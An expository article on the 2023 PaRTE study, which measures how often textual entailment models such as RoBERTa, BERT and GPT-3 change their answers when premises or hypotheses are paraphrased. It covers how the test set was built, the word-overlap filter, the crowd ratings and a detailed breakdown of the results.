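# Testing textual entailment models with paraphrases: the 2023 study by Benjamin Van Durme and colleagues

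## Textual entailment and the reason to test it with paraphrases

Textual entailment is the task of judging whether one sentence would likely be true given another. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested whether computer models built for this task give the same answer when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Their test set, PaRTE, contains 1,126 pairs of an original example and a paraphrased version, built from 914 distinct originals. The five models they tested changed their answers on about 8 to 17% of the pairs, and they judged the models mostly consistent, with room for improvement.

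The paper has five authors: Dhruv Verma and Yash Kumar Lal of Stony Brook University, Shreyashee Sinha of Bloomberg, Benjamin Van Durme of Johns Hopkins University and Adam Poliak of Bryn Mawr College. Van Durme and Poliak had worked together on entailment data since at least 2018, and part of the test's design stems from faults they had found in earlier datasets.

### The task and an example

Recognizing textual entailment (RTE) is also called natural language inference (NLI). A model receives a premise, which it must assume is true, and judges whether a hypothesis follows from it. The standard is an ordinary reader's judgment rather than strict logical proof. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) quotes the definition from the first RTE challenge, under which the hypothesis follows if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis "is most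 likely true".

Verma and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about a G8 summit near Auchterarder, in Scotland. The premise gives the expected cost of security, and the hypothesis says that more than $150 million will probably go on security there. Anyone who accepts the premise would accept the hypothesis, so the right answer is "entailed". The authors then reword both sentences. Two premises and two hypotheses make four pairings:

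| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: leaders "gather", the cost "is expected to top $150 million" | Original: the money "will be probably spent for security" | Entailed |
| Reworded: leaders "meet", the cost "will top $150 million" | Original | Entailed |
| Original | Reworded: the money "will likely be spent on security" | Entailed |
| Reworded | Reworded | Entailed |

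A model that is robust to paraphrase gives the same answer for all four pairings. Each item in PaRTE compares the pairing of the two original sentences with one of the other three.

The two premises in this example differ slightly in meaning. The original reports an expectation, while the reworded one states as fact that the cost "will top" the figure. Someone who distrusts cost forecasts could believe the first and doubt the second. The answer stays the same here because the hypothesis is also hedged, with "probably" or "likely". If the hypothesis had no hedge, the two premises might deserve different answers.

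### Labels and datasets

Entailment datasets use either two labels or three. If the hypothesis about the summit were "Security will cost nothing", the premise would rule it out, and a three-label dataset would label the pair a contradiction. If the hypothesis were "The summit will end a day early", the premise would have no bearing on it, and the label would be neutral. A two-label dataset labels both cases "not entailed" and the rest "entailed".

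The originals in PaRTE come from the Pascal RTE1-3 challenges, the first three rounds of a shared task that began in the mid-2000s. Their test sets contain 2,400 sentence pairs drawn from applications such as question answering, information extraction and summarization, and Verma and colleagues use them with two labels. The challenges' training sets are too small for a large neural network, so Verma and colleagues used MultiNLI for training. MultiNLI is a three-label collection of about 433,000 pairs whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. It extends the older Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in which crowd workers read image captions and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

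A model trained on MultiNLI chooses among three labels, and the researchers merge neutral and contradiction before scoring it on PaRTE. This is common practice, but it makes the test slightly more lenient, because the two-label score stays the same when a paraphrase changes a model's prediction from neutral to contradiction.

Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, who built MultiNLI, argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) that tasks like translation and dialogue require another hard skill besides understanding language, such as producing structured output, which makes a poor result difficult to interpret. An entailment model only has to label a pair of sentences. Yet choosing the right label can depend on almost anything in a language, and Nangia and colleagues wrote in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) that doing it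 well takes "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding". If so, a model's entailment score should reveal a lot about how well it understands language, and the paraphrase test checks that inference.

### From understanding to consistency

Verma and colleagues argue that a model that understands language responds to what sentences mean, so it should give the same answer to two inputs with the same meaning. If it answers them differently, something other than meaning has affected its answers, and to that extent it does not understand. They conclude that consistency across paraphrases is necessary for understanding, but acknowledge that it may not be sufficient, since entailment involves many other phenomena that a model could still get wrong.

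Paraphrasing a premise P as P′ and a hypothesis H as H′ does not change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, because two sentences are paraphrases when each entails the other. If P entails H, then P′ entails H′, because P′ entails P and H entails H′. If P does not entail H, then P′ does not entail H′ either. Otherwise, P would entail H, because P entails P′ and H′ entails H.

This works for strict logical entailment, but RTE requires only that the hypothesis is most likely true, and likelihood falls with each step of inference. If three independent steps each hold with 90% probability, all three hold together with only about 73%. A good paraphrase can therefore change the correct label of a borderline pair, and a model that changes its answer there may be right. Van Durme and colleagues therefore also checked by hand that the original label still fitted each reworded pair.

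Another difficulty is how strictly to read the word "necessary". On a strict reading, a model fails if it changes a single answer, and all five models fail. Van Durme and colleagues instead treat consistency as a matter of degree, which seems sensible, but their argument then no longer establishes how much inconsistency is too much. The study also does not report how often people change their own answers on the same pairs, which would have provided a baseline for the percentages.

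### A classifier that always answers "entailed"

Consistency is not sufficient, because a program can be consistent without understanding anything. A program that ignores its input and always answers "entailed" has a change rate of zero, where the change rate is the percentage of pairs on which the prediction differs between original and paraphrase. The lowest change rate of any model in the study was RoBERTa's, at just under 8%. The program's accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the correct label, equals the share of entailed pairs in the data, so it scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of both labels.

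This program passes the test by design. Verma and colleagues count a changed prediction as a failure even where the original prediction was wrong, because a robust model should give the same answer, even a wrong one, when only the wording changes. Most earlier tests of particular linguistic phenomena measured accuracy on specially chosen examples. The change rate measures consistency instead, so it needs an accuracy figure next to it, which the paper also reports.

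A real model can also end up giving the same answer to everything. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on ten entailment datasets, and on four of them it always predicted the most common label. On one of the four, a test of adjectives called Add-one RTE, this gave 85.3% accuracy.

### Models that see only the hypothesis

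That collapse was a side result. Van Durme was among the five authors of the 2018 paper, and its main question was whether a model could do well on entailment data without ever seeing the premise. Such a model cannot be judging whether one sentence follows from another, because it has only one sentence. Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a competitive neural network of the time that encodes a sentence as a list of numbers and feeds the result to a classifier, and cut out the premise. They compared this hypothesis-only baseline with the simplest baseline there is, which always picks the most common label. It did significantly better on six of the ten datasets:

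| Dataset | Hypothesis only (accuracy, %) | Most common label (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set, same genres as in training) | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR (properties of the participants in an event) | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail (school science questions) | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI (common-sense inference) | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 61.1 | 57.5 |

On SPR the crippled model even beat the best published result for a full one, 80.6%.

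Single words are part of the explanation. For each word, the authors divided the number of times it occurs under a given label by the number of times it occurs overall. In SNLI, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of those with "sleeping". The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a crowd worker can quickly produce a false statement by writing that the person is asleep. Other clues are harder to dismiss. In SPR, the model correctly predicted that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Those predictions reflect knowledge about the world, but they don't depend on reading a premise.

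This finding matters for the paraphrase test because in 402 of PaRTE's 1,126 pairs, only the premise differs between the two versions. A hypothesis-only model receives the same input both times and must give the same answer, so it would look perfectly robust on more than a third of the test. Most of the 2023 models were trained on MultiNLI, one of the datasets where the hypothesis alone helps predict the label. Some of the stability that Verma and colleagues measured could in principle come from models relying on the hypothesis, but they did not run a hypothesis-only model on PaRTE, so how much is unknown. The hypothesis-only baseline is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a version built on a newer encoder, ELECTRA, with the same three labels.

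### Earlier tests of paraphrase and other phenomena

FN+, the dataset in the last row of the table, was itself a paraphrase test. White and colleagues, with Van Durme as last author, made it in 2017 by recasting, their term for automatically converting existing human annotations of some aspect of meaning into entailment pairs. They produced 312,873 pairs from three collections. The FN+ pairs came from sentences in which a program had swapped one word and people had rated how much of the meaning remained. For example, "So our work must continue" entails "So our labor must continue", but "Friday had beautiful weather" does not entail that Friday had a beautiful forecast.

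White and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on examples of the same kind. It reached 80.5% on FN+ and 80.6% on SPR, but only 49.5%, no better than chance, on a dataset that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. They concluded that paraphrase seemed the easiest of the three, though the network scored almost the same on SPR. FN+ also tests something different from PaRTE. In FN+ the model must judge whether a paraphrased sentence keeps the meaning of the original, whereas PaRTE uses paraphrases only to reword questions about something else, such as the cost of a summit.

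A year later, the hypothesis-only work exposed a flaw in FN+. Swapping words automatically often produces bad grammar, especially when the new word does not fit, so a model could get answers right by detecting ungrammatical sentences. Poliak, Naradowsky and their co-authors examined 50 hypotheses that their model had correctly labeled not entailed and 50 that it had correctly labeled entailed. Only 20% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 88% of the second. Verma and colleagues cite this flaw as their reason for having crowd workers check the grammar of every paraphrase.

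*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018), again with Van Durme as last author, continued recasting on a larger scale. It converted 13 datasets covering seven phenomena, including puns, sentiment and whether an event took place, into about 570,000 pairs. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 70.2% on MultiNLI but, without further training, only 54.9% on the pairs about whether events happened. A hypothesis-only model trained on those pairs reached 69.1%. This casts doubt on the idea that a good MultiNLI score reflects nearly the full complexity of language. Poliak and colleagues concluded, as the 2023 paper later would, that a high score might not prove human-level understanding, but a system with a low score should not be credited with it.

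Two of Van Durme's 2025 papers address reliability using a model's confidence. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme let reasoning models decline to answer mathematics problems when their confidence was below a threshold. This greatly improved the models' scores when a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme had an unsure model give a vaguer answer instead of none, which required grouping answers with the same meaning. The usual tool for this is an entailment model run in both directions, but they decided against it, partly because such models are often too sensitive to surface variation.

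## Making and checking the paraphrases

Verma and colleagues selected the paraphrases in PaRTE from 14,400 machine-written sentences, fewer than one in ten of which passed the checks. They first filtered out rewrites that were too close to the original wording. Crowd workers then rated the rest for grammar and meaning, and the researchers checked by hand that the original label still fitted each reworded pair.

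The paper cites the long history of the RTE1-3 challenges as its reason for starting from their test sets. Poliak (2020) gave fuller reasons in *Revisiting Recognizing Textual Entailment for Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Van Durme supervised and that contains an earlier version of PaRTE. Poliak chose the challenges because their labels were known to be high quality and their examples came from several applications. Paraphrasing MultiNLI instead would have brought in the social stereotypes and clues to the labels that crowd workers introduce when they write hypotheses.

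### Generating the rewrites

The 2,400 test pairs contain 4,800 sentences, and a paraphrasing program generated three new versions of each. The program was Vamsi's *T5_Paraphrase_Paws*, an English-language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is a version of T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, further trained on a paraphrase dataset called PAWS. The program picks each word partly at random from at most the 120 most likely candidates, so it can produce different rewrites of the same sentence.

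Before relying on the paraphraser, the researchers read its output for a sample of 100 sentence pairs and found grammatical errors in fewer than 8% of the sentences. Some errors were repetitions, such as "British servicemen detained" becoming "British servicemen detained by British servicemen detained". Others were wrong word forms, such as "direct" for "directly" in "can direct answer specific queries".

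Near-copies were a much bigger problem, probably because of the training data. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) wanted to improve programs that detect paraphrases, which tended to accept any two sentences with the same words. The programs treated "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as equivalent, for example. To fix this, the researchers made a set of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, some of them paraphrases and some not. One of the paraphrases says that a musician "founded" a rock band instead of "formed" it and changes nothing else. Such pairs are good for teaching a program to notice small differences, but a program that learns to write paraphrases from them is trained mostly on examples that reuse the original's words.

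### The word-overlap filter

Verma and colleagues wanted to test more than the replacement of single words, so they measured how much each rewrite overlapped with its original. Their measure was the Jaccard index, the number of different words that two sentences share divided by the number of different words that occur in either. If A and B are the two sets of words, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score ranges from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. Suppose two sentences have ten words each, with no repetitions, and share eight. Together they have 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 different words, so the score is 8/12 = 0.67, and the rewrite passes because this is below the threshold of 0.75. If the sentences share nine words, the score is 9/11 = 0.82, and the filter drops the rewrite. The reworded premise about the G8 summit and its original share 17 of their 24 different words,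 ignoring punctuation, so the rewrite only just passes with a score of 0.71.

More generally, if a rewrite replaces r of the n different words in a sentence, the score is (n − r)/(n + r), which is 0.75 when r is one seventh of n. A seven-word hypothesis reaches 0.75 with one new word, while a 35-word premise needs five. A program that makes only one or two changes per sentence will therefore fail more often on long sentences, and RTE premises are usually longer than their hypotheses. The counts fit this pattern, as 956 of the 7,200 rewritten premises passed (13%), compared with 1,493 of the 7,200 rewritten hypotheses (21%). The filter removed 83% of the program's output, leaving 2,449 sentences.

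The Jaccard index ignores word order, so the two flight descriptions above score a perfect 1. So do "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia", which really are paraphrases. The filter removes every rewrite that only rearranges the original, whether or not the meaning has changed. PaRTE can include reordered sentences, as the summit example shows, but only if they also add or drop words.

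According to the paper's appendix, however, the researchers discarded rewrites with "at most a 25% lexical overlap" with the original, which would have removed the freest paraphrases and kept the near-copies. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the same sentence gives the aim as going beyond simple word replacement, and a 25% cutoff would work against that. It would also have kept nearly all of the 14,400 sentences, since the program stays so close to its input. The documentation for StonyBrookNLP's *parte*, the study's code, agrees with the main text. It describes the Jaccard score as a way to ensure lexical diversity and gives 0.75 as the default threshold. The appendix's wording may come from the thesis, where Poliak reports discarding rewrites with "at most a 80% lexical overlap" for the same stated purpose.

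### Ratings by crowd workers

A rewrite with a low overlap score may have changed the meaning as well as the wording, so Verma and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at roughly $14.20 an hour, to score how closely each remaining rewrite matched its original in meaning. A score of 100 meant identical meanings, and 0 meant that the rewrite was irrelevant to the original or contradicted it. The workers also marked whether each rewrite was grammatical. The researchers kept the grammatical rewrites that scored above 75, which left 550 premises and 800 hypotheses.

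| Stage | Premises | Hypotheses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites generated | 7,200 | 7,200 | 14,400 |
| Left after the word-overlap filter | 956 | 1,493 | 2,449 |
| Left after the crowd ratings | 550 | 800 | 1,350 |

The study included the grammar question because Poliak and colleagues had found that bad grammar in FN+ helped reveal the labels. One of FN+'s ungrammatical hypotheses was "unemployment is at an all-time poor", where the original had "low".

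PaRTE is less exposed to this fault because the same program rewrote both entailed and non-entailed examples. But bad grammar would cause a different problem in a test of consistency. If a model changed its answer after reading that servicemen had been "detained by British servicemen detained", nobody could tell whether the paraphrasing or the garbled grammar had caused the change.

The reliability of the ratings is hard to judge. The researchers did not screen the workers, and the paper does not report how many people rated each sentence or how well they agreed. For PAWS, Zhang and colleagues had five people judge each pair and used only the pairs on which at least four agreed. For an earlier version of PaRTE, Poliak set a higher minimum score than the 2023 study did, accepting only scores from 90 to 99, and excluded perfect scores as a simple guard against bad annotators.

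Even that threshold let some odd sentences through. In the thesis's example, a premise about a G8 summit mentions leaders of "the world's major industrial democracies", which the rewrite changes to "the world's largest industrial lords". The hypothesis that the summit "took place on June 8-10" becomes the ungrammatical "was in June 8-10". A threshold of 75 presumably admits more sentences like these.

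### From sentences to pairs

Some original sentences still had two or three acceptable rewrites, so Verma and colleagues kept the one that workers had rated closest in meaning. This left 415 original pairs with a new premise and 631 with a new hypothesis, including 132 with both.

An original with only one rewritten sentence yields one test item, which pairs the new premise or hypothesis with the old version of the other sentence. An original with both sentences rewritten yields three: new premise with old hypothesis, old premise with new hypothesis, and both new. Subtracting the 132 originals with both from each group leaves 283 with only a new premise and 499 with only a new hypothesis. That makes 283 + 499 + 132 = 914 originals and 283 + 499 + 3 × 132 = 1,178 test items.

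The thesis version used only originals with acceptable rewrites of both sentences, and just 379 qualified. The 2023 study relaxed that rule and kept many more originals, though still only 38% of the 2,400 it started with. Relaxing the rule also made the set uneven, because the 132 originals with two rewrites supply a third of the items. Each of their rewrites appears twice, once alone and once in combination, so a model's error on one awkward rewrite can count twice.

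### Checking that the label still holds

A good paraphrase can still change the right answer. For example, given the premise "Several hundred people attended", most readers would accept the hypothesis "More than 250 people attended", since "several hundred" suggests at least three hundred. The paraphrase "Hundreds of people attended" means nearly the same and would probably get a high rating, but it could describe a crowd of 200. The crowd workers could not catch this because they compared a sentence with its rewrite and did not judge whether the hypothesis still followed.

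In the thesis, Poliak carried the original labels over to the paraphrased examples and left open whether to relabel them. For the 2023 study, the researchers checked the 1,178 pairs by hand and removed 52 whose original label might no longer be right.

| | New premise only | New hypothesis only | Both new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 415 | 631 | 132 | 1,178 |
| Removed | 13 | 29 | 10 | 52 |
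| Share removed | 3.1% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Finished test set | 402 | 602 | 122 | 1,126 |

The share is highest where both sentences are new, as expected if each rewrite separately risks changing the meaning, but ten pairs are too few to prove much. The paper still gives 914 as the number of originals after this step. This is correct only if every original that lost a pair kept at least one other, so the true number may be slightly lower.

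Rewording had changed the correct answer for the 52 removed pairs. If they had stayed in the set, a model that answered all of them correctly, before and after the rewording, would have changed its prediction each time and seemed inconsistent. These changes alone would have given it a change rate of 4.4%, more than half the rate that RoBERTa, the most consistent model in the study, had on the finished set. Any changes to the correct answer that the researchers missed would have the same effect on a smaller scale, and the paper does not report whether more than one person judged each pair.

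The researchers could also have kept the 52 pairs and given them new labels, which would have tested whether a model changes its answer when it should. Without them, PaRTE penalizes only unwarranted changes, so a model can overlook small but real differences in meaning without penalty.

### The 44% error rate

*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) cites a much worse figure for the quality of this data, an error rate of about 44% for the 2023 study, while discussing how much automatically generated data survives quality checks. If that figure describes PaRTE, nearly half of its paraphrases are faulty.

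Of the 2,449 rewrites that reached the crowd workers, 1,350 passed and 1,099 were rejected, a rejection rate of 44.9%. The figure in MERGE is close to this rate and most likely refers to it. If so, it describes the paraphrasing program's raw output after near-copies were removed, and the 1,099 rejected sentences are not in the test set. The figure could also be the result of a misplaced decimal point, since the label check removed 4.4% of the pairs, but those pairs are not in the test set either. In their overview of similar datasets, Zgreabăn and colleagues list the 2023 study as one in which people checked every example.

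The rejection rate suggests that the program was bad at preserving meaning. The researchers had found grammatical errors in fewer than 8% of the sentences they sampled, so most rejections were probably for changed meaning, unless the workers were much stricter about grammar. The filter had already removed most of the near-copies of the input, which preserve meaning easily.

### Remaining weaknesses

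The paraphrases that were kept may still be too easy. A rewrite can pass the filter with six words out of seven unchanged, and the program that wrote the paraphrases was trained on pairs with high overlap. People often rephrase far more freely, and later work found machine-made paraphrases easier for models than human-written ones. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) took the opposite approach from PAWS and sought paraphrases that shared as few words as possible. The models in the 2023 study might well have changed their answers more often on rewrites like those.

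Paraphrasing also changes how many words the premise and hypothesis share. Entailment models are known to use this overlap as a shortcut, and Zgreabăn and colleagues argue that models may do worse on heavily modified examples because the shortcut no longer works, rather than because they fail to reason. This seems only a partial objection to PaRTE. A model that changes its answer because two sentences now share fewer words is responding to wording rather than meaning, which the test is meant to detect. The objection does mean that a changed answer reveals less about why the model changed it.

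PaRTE is entirely in English, and Verma and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to models for other languages. They suggest that others use the same method to build test sets in those languages. That would take a paraphraser and a labeled entailment dataset in the new language, and probably a different overlap threshold. In Finnish or Turkish, for example, rearranging a sentence often changes the endings of its words, so a Jaccard index based on whole words could be low even for a near-copy, which would then pass as a free paraphrase.

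## Running the models and counting changed predictions

Verma and colleagues ran five models on both versions of each of the 1,126 pairs and counted how often the prediction changed. RoBERTa's predictions changed least often, on 7.99% of the pairs, and those of a small network called BiLSTM changed most often, on 16.69%. Newer models have superseded all five since the 2023 study.

### The five models

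The simplest model is a bag of words (BoW). It looks up every word of a sentence in GloVe, a published list that gives each word 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. It then averages each of the 300 numbers over the sentence. A small classifier compares the averages for the premise and the hypothesis and chooses a label. Averaging discards word order, so a rewrite that only rearranged a sentence could not change this model's answer, but the word-overlap filter had already removed such rewrites.

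The BiLSTM uses the same numbers to represent each word but reads the sentence word by word in both directions, so word order can affect its answer. Both models read only the first 50 words of a sentence, so rewording after that point doesn't affect their predictions.

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are transformers, a type of network that relates each word in a text to all the others. Both had already learned to predict missing words in large amounts of text. Verma and colleagues trained them further on MultiNLI for five passes through the data, and trained the two simpler models from scratch on the same data for 15 passes. All four models learned to predict MultiNLI's three labels, which the researchers merged into two for scoring.

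GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, was not trained on the task. The researchers gave it the premise and the hypothesis and asked, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" They limited its output to one token (a word or part of a word), and the output was always "yes" or "no". They also set it to always output the most likely token, so a changed answer should reflect the new wording and not random sampling.

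"GPT-3" was by then the name of a family of models, and Verma and colleagues do not specify which one they used. In the documentation published with the code, StonyBrookNLP writes only "GPT-3 using OpenAI's API". The GPT-3 in the paraphrase study scored 80.90%. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured 80.1% accuracy on RTE for text-davinci-003, a late GPT-3 model, also without task training. Text-davinci-003 is therefore a reasonable guess, but Qin and colleagues used a different prompt and only 277 examples, so the match could be a coincidence.

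The missing name matters because nobody can now easily repeat the GPT-3 test. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw its older completion models, including text-davinci-003, on January 4, 2024. From then on, requests for the original GPT-3 models by their short names, such as "davinci", would go to replacements.

### The results

| Model | Change rate (%) | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on paraphrases (%) | Accuracy on MultiNLI (%) |
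|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 7.99 | 83.83 | 82.59 | 92.68 |
| BERT | 9.50 | 72.11 | 72.55 | 90.04 |
| GPT-3 | 10.12 | 80.90 | 79.12 | not tested |
| BoW | 15.27 | 53.99 | 54.70 | 67.97 |
| BiLSTM | 16.69 | 51.59 | 51.24 | 66.68 |

The researchers calculated accuracy on the originals over 1,126 examples, only 914 of them distinct, because they counted each original once for every paraphrased version it had.

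BoW and BiLSTM score barely above the 50% that guessing would give on evenly divided labels, but their answers are not random. A model that tossed a coin for every input would change its answer on half the pairs, and these two change theirs on about one in six. Their answers depend fairly consistently on something in the wording, but it has little to do with whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Verma and colleagues therefore caution that the higher change rates of these two models may be associated with their poor performance on the task.

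The models' MultiNLI scores may be weaker than they look. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which Van Durme co-wrote, reports 86.3% on MultiNLI for BERT-large, well below the 90.04% in the 2023 study. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 study merged the labels on this test too, which makes it easier. In that case, a program that always answered "not entailed" would score about two thirds, and BoW and BiLSTM would have learned almost nothing from training.

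Better models of the same type as BERT and RoBERTa now exist. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, and a model of similar size by Weller and colleagues reaches 91.3% on MultiNLI, five points above BERT-large. But people downloaded the smaller version of BERT 90 million times in March 2025 alone, so its weaknesses still have some practical importance.

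### Why the researchers counted changes

No model's accuracy changes by more than two percentage points between the originals and the paraphrases. Verma and colleagues argue that accuracy alone understates the effect of paraphrasing, because right answers that turn wrong and wrong answers that turn right cancel out.

RoBERTa shows how this happens. The following counts are derived from the published percentages. RoBERTa answered 944 of the 1,126 originals correctly (83.83%) and 182 incorrectly. After the paraphrasing,

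- 52 of the 944 right answers turned wrong (5.5%), and
- 38 of the 182 wrong answers turned right (20.88%).

In total, 90 answers change (7.99% of the pairs), 52 from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. The number of right answers therefore falls only from 944 to 944 − 52 + 38 = 930, which is 82.59%. The accuracy figures show only this net loss of 14 answers because the other 76 changes cancel out.

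With BERT, paraphrasing even seems to help. It changed its answer on 107 pairs and finished with five more right answers than before, 817 instead of 812. Because there are only two labels, every change either loses a right answer or gains one. Losses and gains therefore add up to 107 and differ by 5, which gives 51 losses and 56 gains. The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Total changes | Net effect on right answers |
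|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoW | 82 | 90 | 172 | +8 |
| BiLSTM | 96 | 92 | 188 | −4 |
| BERT | 51 | 56 | 107 | +5 |
| RoBERTa | 52 | 38 | 90 | −14 |
| GPT-3 | 67 | 47 | 114 | −20 |

None of the net effects is large enough to rule out chance. If paraphrasing made the examples no harder, losses and gains would tend to be about equal, but a split at least as uneven as RoBERTa's 52 to 38 would still occur about one time in six. GPT-3's split is the most uneven, but it is not statistically significant by the usual standard either. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have shown no clear effect for any of the five models.

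Larger models show the same pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 language models and found that paraphrasing usually changed accuracy only modestly, while many individual answers switched between right and wrong. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that a small model changed 251 answers on a science quiz, but its score fell by only 1.9 points.

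Verma and colleagues expect a robust model to keep even its wrong answers when a problem is reworded, so RoBERTa's 38 gains count as failures just as much as its 52 losses. The losses are worse for someone using the model, but a gain that depends on the wording is not much of an improvement, since another rewording may undo it.

### Which answers changed

The transformers' wrong answers were much less stable than their right ones. RoBERTa changed about 20% of its wrong answers and about 6% of its right ones. The counts above give 18% and 6% for BERT, and 22% and 7% for GPT-3. For BiLSTM the two rates were almost equal, at about 17% each, as one would expect from a model whose right answers are mostly luck.

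A probable reason is that models have low confidence in some of their predictions. These predictions are more likely to be wrong, and a small change in wording is enough to change them. Verma and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by comparing the confidence that models assign to their predictions, but they leave it to future work.

This difference also complicates the comparison between models, because a model with fewer wrong answers has fewer unstable answers. If RoBERTa had as many wrong answers as BERT but still changed its right and wrong answers at its own rates, it would change about 9.8% of its answers, slightly more than BERT's 9.5%. RoBERTa's lower change rate may come entirely from its higher accuracy.

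Among the four models trained on MultiNLI, the change rate falls steadily as accuracy rises. GPT-3 doesn't fit this pattern, since it is almost nine points more accurate than BERT but changes its answers slightly more often. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that better performance might not automatically make a model more robust. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak, because GPT-3 and BERT differ in consistency by only seven pairs out of 1,126, which could easily be chance, and GPT-3 was doing the task without any training for it. RoBERTa's lead over BERT is also small, at 17 pairs. The three transformers lead the two simpler models by at least 58 pairs, which is much less likely to be chance.

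The researchers found no meaningful difference in how often predictions changed between entailed and not-entailed examples. They suggest that PaRTE may therefore be free of statistical irregularities tied to the labels, such as the telltale words that let a hypothesis-only model do well on SNLI, but this doesn't follow. If a telltale word survived the rewording, a model that relied on it would keep its answer whichever label was correct, and the change rates for the two labels could still be equal. Testing a hypothesis-only model would be a better check, and the published code has an option for training and testing one.

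Verma and colleagues also compared the three transformers on examples from question answering, information extraction, summarization and other tasks, and found that no task was reliably harder than the rest.

### Rewording both sentences

In 122 of the pairs, both the premise and the hypothesis are paraphrased. All five models changed their answers more often on these pairs than on the 1,004 with only one paraphrased sentence, with differences of 3.55 to 6.01 percentage points. Verma and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models are less robust than one would want.

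The comparison is based on few examples. RoBERTa changed its answer on about 15 of the 122 pairs (12.3%) and on 75 of the other 1,004 (7.5%). A rough 95% interval for the first figure is 8 to 19%, so the true rate could be almost the same as for a single rewording or more than twice as high. The agreement among the five models is weaker evidence because they were all tested on the same 122 pairs. If a few of the rewrites were awkward or slightly changed the meaning, they could have pushed all five models in the same direction.

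Some increase is also to be expected simply because there are two chances for the answer to change. Suppose that each rewording flips the answer with probability p, independently of the other. With two labels, two flips cancel out, so the final answer differs only if exactly one of the rewordings flips it. The probability of that is

2p(1 − p)

For RoBERTa, p is about 0.075, which gives 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.139, or about 14%. The observed rate of 12.3% is a little lower. The other models also fall below the figure that the formula gives:

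| Model | One sentence reworded (%) | Both reworded (%) | Expected from two independent rewordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoW | 14.8 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| BiLSTM | 16.0 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| BERT | 9.0 | 13.9 | 16.3 |
| RoBERTa | 7.5 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 17.6 |

The observed rates in this table are also derived from the published percentages. The rates for BiLSTM and GPT-3 are approximate because no whole number of changed answers gives exactly the published differences.

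More rewording does seem to change more predictions, but there is no sign that models handle one reworded sentence well and fail on two. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that rewording the premise changes predictions as often as rewording the hypothesis. It also takes p from pairs that mostly come from other originals, and examples where both sentences had acceptable rewrites may be easier in general. A fairer comparison would use only the originals with both sentences rewritten, which appear in PaRTE with each new sentence alone and usually with both together. The published data would allow this comparison, but the paper does not include it.

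### Model selection and single runs

After each pass through the training data, Verma and colleagues measured accuracy on a separate development set and kept the version of the model that did best. This is normal practice, but their development set contained RTE examples that they had also paraphrased. They therefore chose versions that did well on paraphrased text, which could make the four trained models look slightly more robust. The effect is probably small, because they selected for accuracy, not consistency, and had only five versions each of BERT and RoBERTa to choose from. GPT-3 was not selected this way, which is another reason not to read much into the fact that it changed seven more predictions than BERT.

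The paper also reports only one result per model. Retraining a network from a different random starting point produces somewhat different predictions, and the change rate would vary too. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether differences as small as the one between BERT and RoBERTa would appear again.

### The authors' verdict

The paper's abstract gives the range of change rates as "8-16%", although BiLSTM's 16.69% would round to 17%. Verma and colleagues interpret these figures fairly generously, calling the models robust to paraphrases because most predictions stay the same. They qualify this by pointing to the pairs in which both sentences are new, and conclude that predictions are "usually consistent", with "still room for improvement".

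This verdict is milder than "brittle" and fits the numbers better, since RoBERTa gave the same answer on 1,036 of the 1,126 pairs. The reservation is also justified, but the 122 double paraphrases are weak support for it. A better reason for caution is that RoBERTa went from a right answer to a wrong one on 52 pairs when only the wording changed.

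## Later paraphrase tests of entailment models and large language models

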